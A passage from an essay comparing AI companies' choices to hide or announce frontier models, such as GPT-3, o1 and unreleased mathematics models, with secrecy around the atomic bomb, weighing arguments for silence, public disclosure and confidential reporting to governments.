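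OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper partly because some staff worried about speeding up progress towards more powerful AI. One of them told Toby Shevlane that postponing the paper was something they could do about this, but that a few months "doesn't really count". They also found the wait nerve-racking, because a rival might publish first. To attract less attention, OpenAI wrote the paper to be boring and didn't publish its usual blog post. This worked for about seven weeks, until users of its online service began showing off what GPT-3 could do.

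Cottier advises a company acting alone to hide even the existence of its model. Withholding the software and data would slow rivals a little, but they would still learn from the model's announcement that the project had succeeded. He estimates that GPT-3 sped up its biggest rivals by about six months, which suggests roughly how much time complete silence would have gained.

Complete silence is also hard to maintain. Cottier suspects that researchers at different laboratories sometimes hear about one another's secret models, and he found an article that seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 11 months before the company announced it. Rumours also preceded o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported that a project called Q* had impressed some OpenAI staff by solving school-level mathematics problems, and in July 2024, two months before the o1 preview, it reported that the project was now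 called Strawberry.

Companies have also become more reluctant to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. This may make each secret easier to keep. Flerov could learn from missing papers because physicists normally published their results, but if a company publishes little about its best models, nobody can conclude much from its silence about one of them.

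At the same time, companies readily announce what their unreleased models have achieved. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and that it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's first results on the zeta function also came from unreleased models. These announcements help companies attract customers, investors and staff without letting rivals query the model. They also give rivals proof of feasibility, which was the one thing the Franck committee had thought worth hiding.

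### Silence or disclosure?

Supporters of silence argue that it gives the leader more time and its rivals less reason to hurry. Franck's committee agreed, provided that international control was out of reach, and Shurcliff held a version of this view. In AI, Cottier argues that developers should examine more carefully whether they are really in a race to publish, because the harm of speeding up everyone's progress may outweigh the benefit of publishing first. Bostrom's work on information hazards supports the same caution.

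Bohr, Bush and Conant thought that secrecy would feed an arms race. In September 1945 Bush told Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". The argument for disclosure in AI also concerns the public. In *Time* in October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst usually wary of regulation, proposed that companies disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them, rather than waiting until they release a product. Otherwise a company could use a very powerful model internally while legislators and the public planned for a weaker one. Outside researchers also couldn't check the powerful model for faults. When Meta's researchers released their copy of GPT-3, they similarly complained that restricted access held back work on problems such as bias.

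As Meta's complaint suggests, withholding a model that everybody knows about can encourage others to copy it. EleutherAI and Meta both tried to copy GPT-3 partly because OpenAI would not share it. Announcing a model proves to rivals that it can be built, and withholding it gives them a reason to build their own, much as the McMahon Act gave Britain a reason to build its own bomb.

Hiding a model's existence avoids this problem, but it may not reduce racing. Franck's committee recalled living in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. The Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but their work was secret, so the Allies had to allow that it might be going well. A company that suspects a competitor of hiding a breakthrough may react the same way, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars because of a false rumour.

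Silence therefore seems most useful when rivals doubt that an approach works and have no particular reason to suspect that anyone is succeeding with it. This was partly true of the Soviet leaders before August 1945, who knew about the American project but kept their own small. If the Americans had tested their bomb in New Mexico and then said nothing, Beria might have kept doubting his spies for some time. But they would surely have reported the test's success, and nobody can say how long Moscow would have waited. Once the United States had decided to use the bomb on a city, the delay that Franck's committee hoped for was no longer possible, so we cannot learn from the events of 1945 how long it would have lasted.

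For other dangerous results, a company could tell a government or independent inspectors what its model can do without telling its competitors. This would warn the authorities and keep rivals uncertain, at least until someone leaked the result. Bush and Conant proposed similar inspections of atomic plants, although their plan also required countries to share the science. Confidential reporting does little for the public, and it works only if the company reports honestly or the inspectors can see enough to check its claims.

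The Soviet Union tried to conceal its first atomic bomb test on 29 August 1949, but American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific within days, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Soviet Union had hidden its first reactor for much longer. A new AI model is more like the reactor, since training one releases nothing into the air that a rival could collect.
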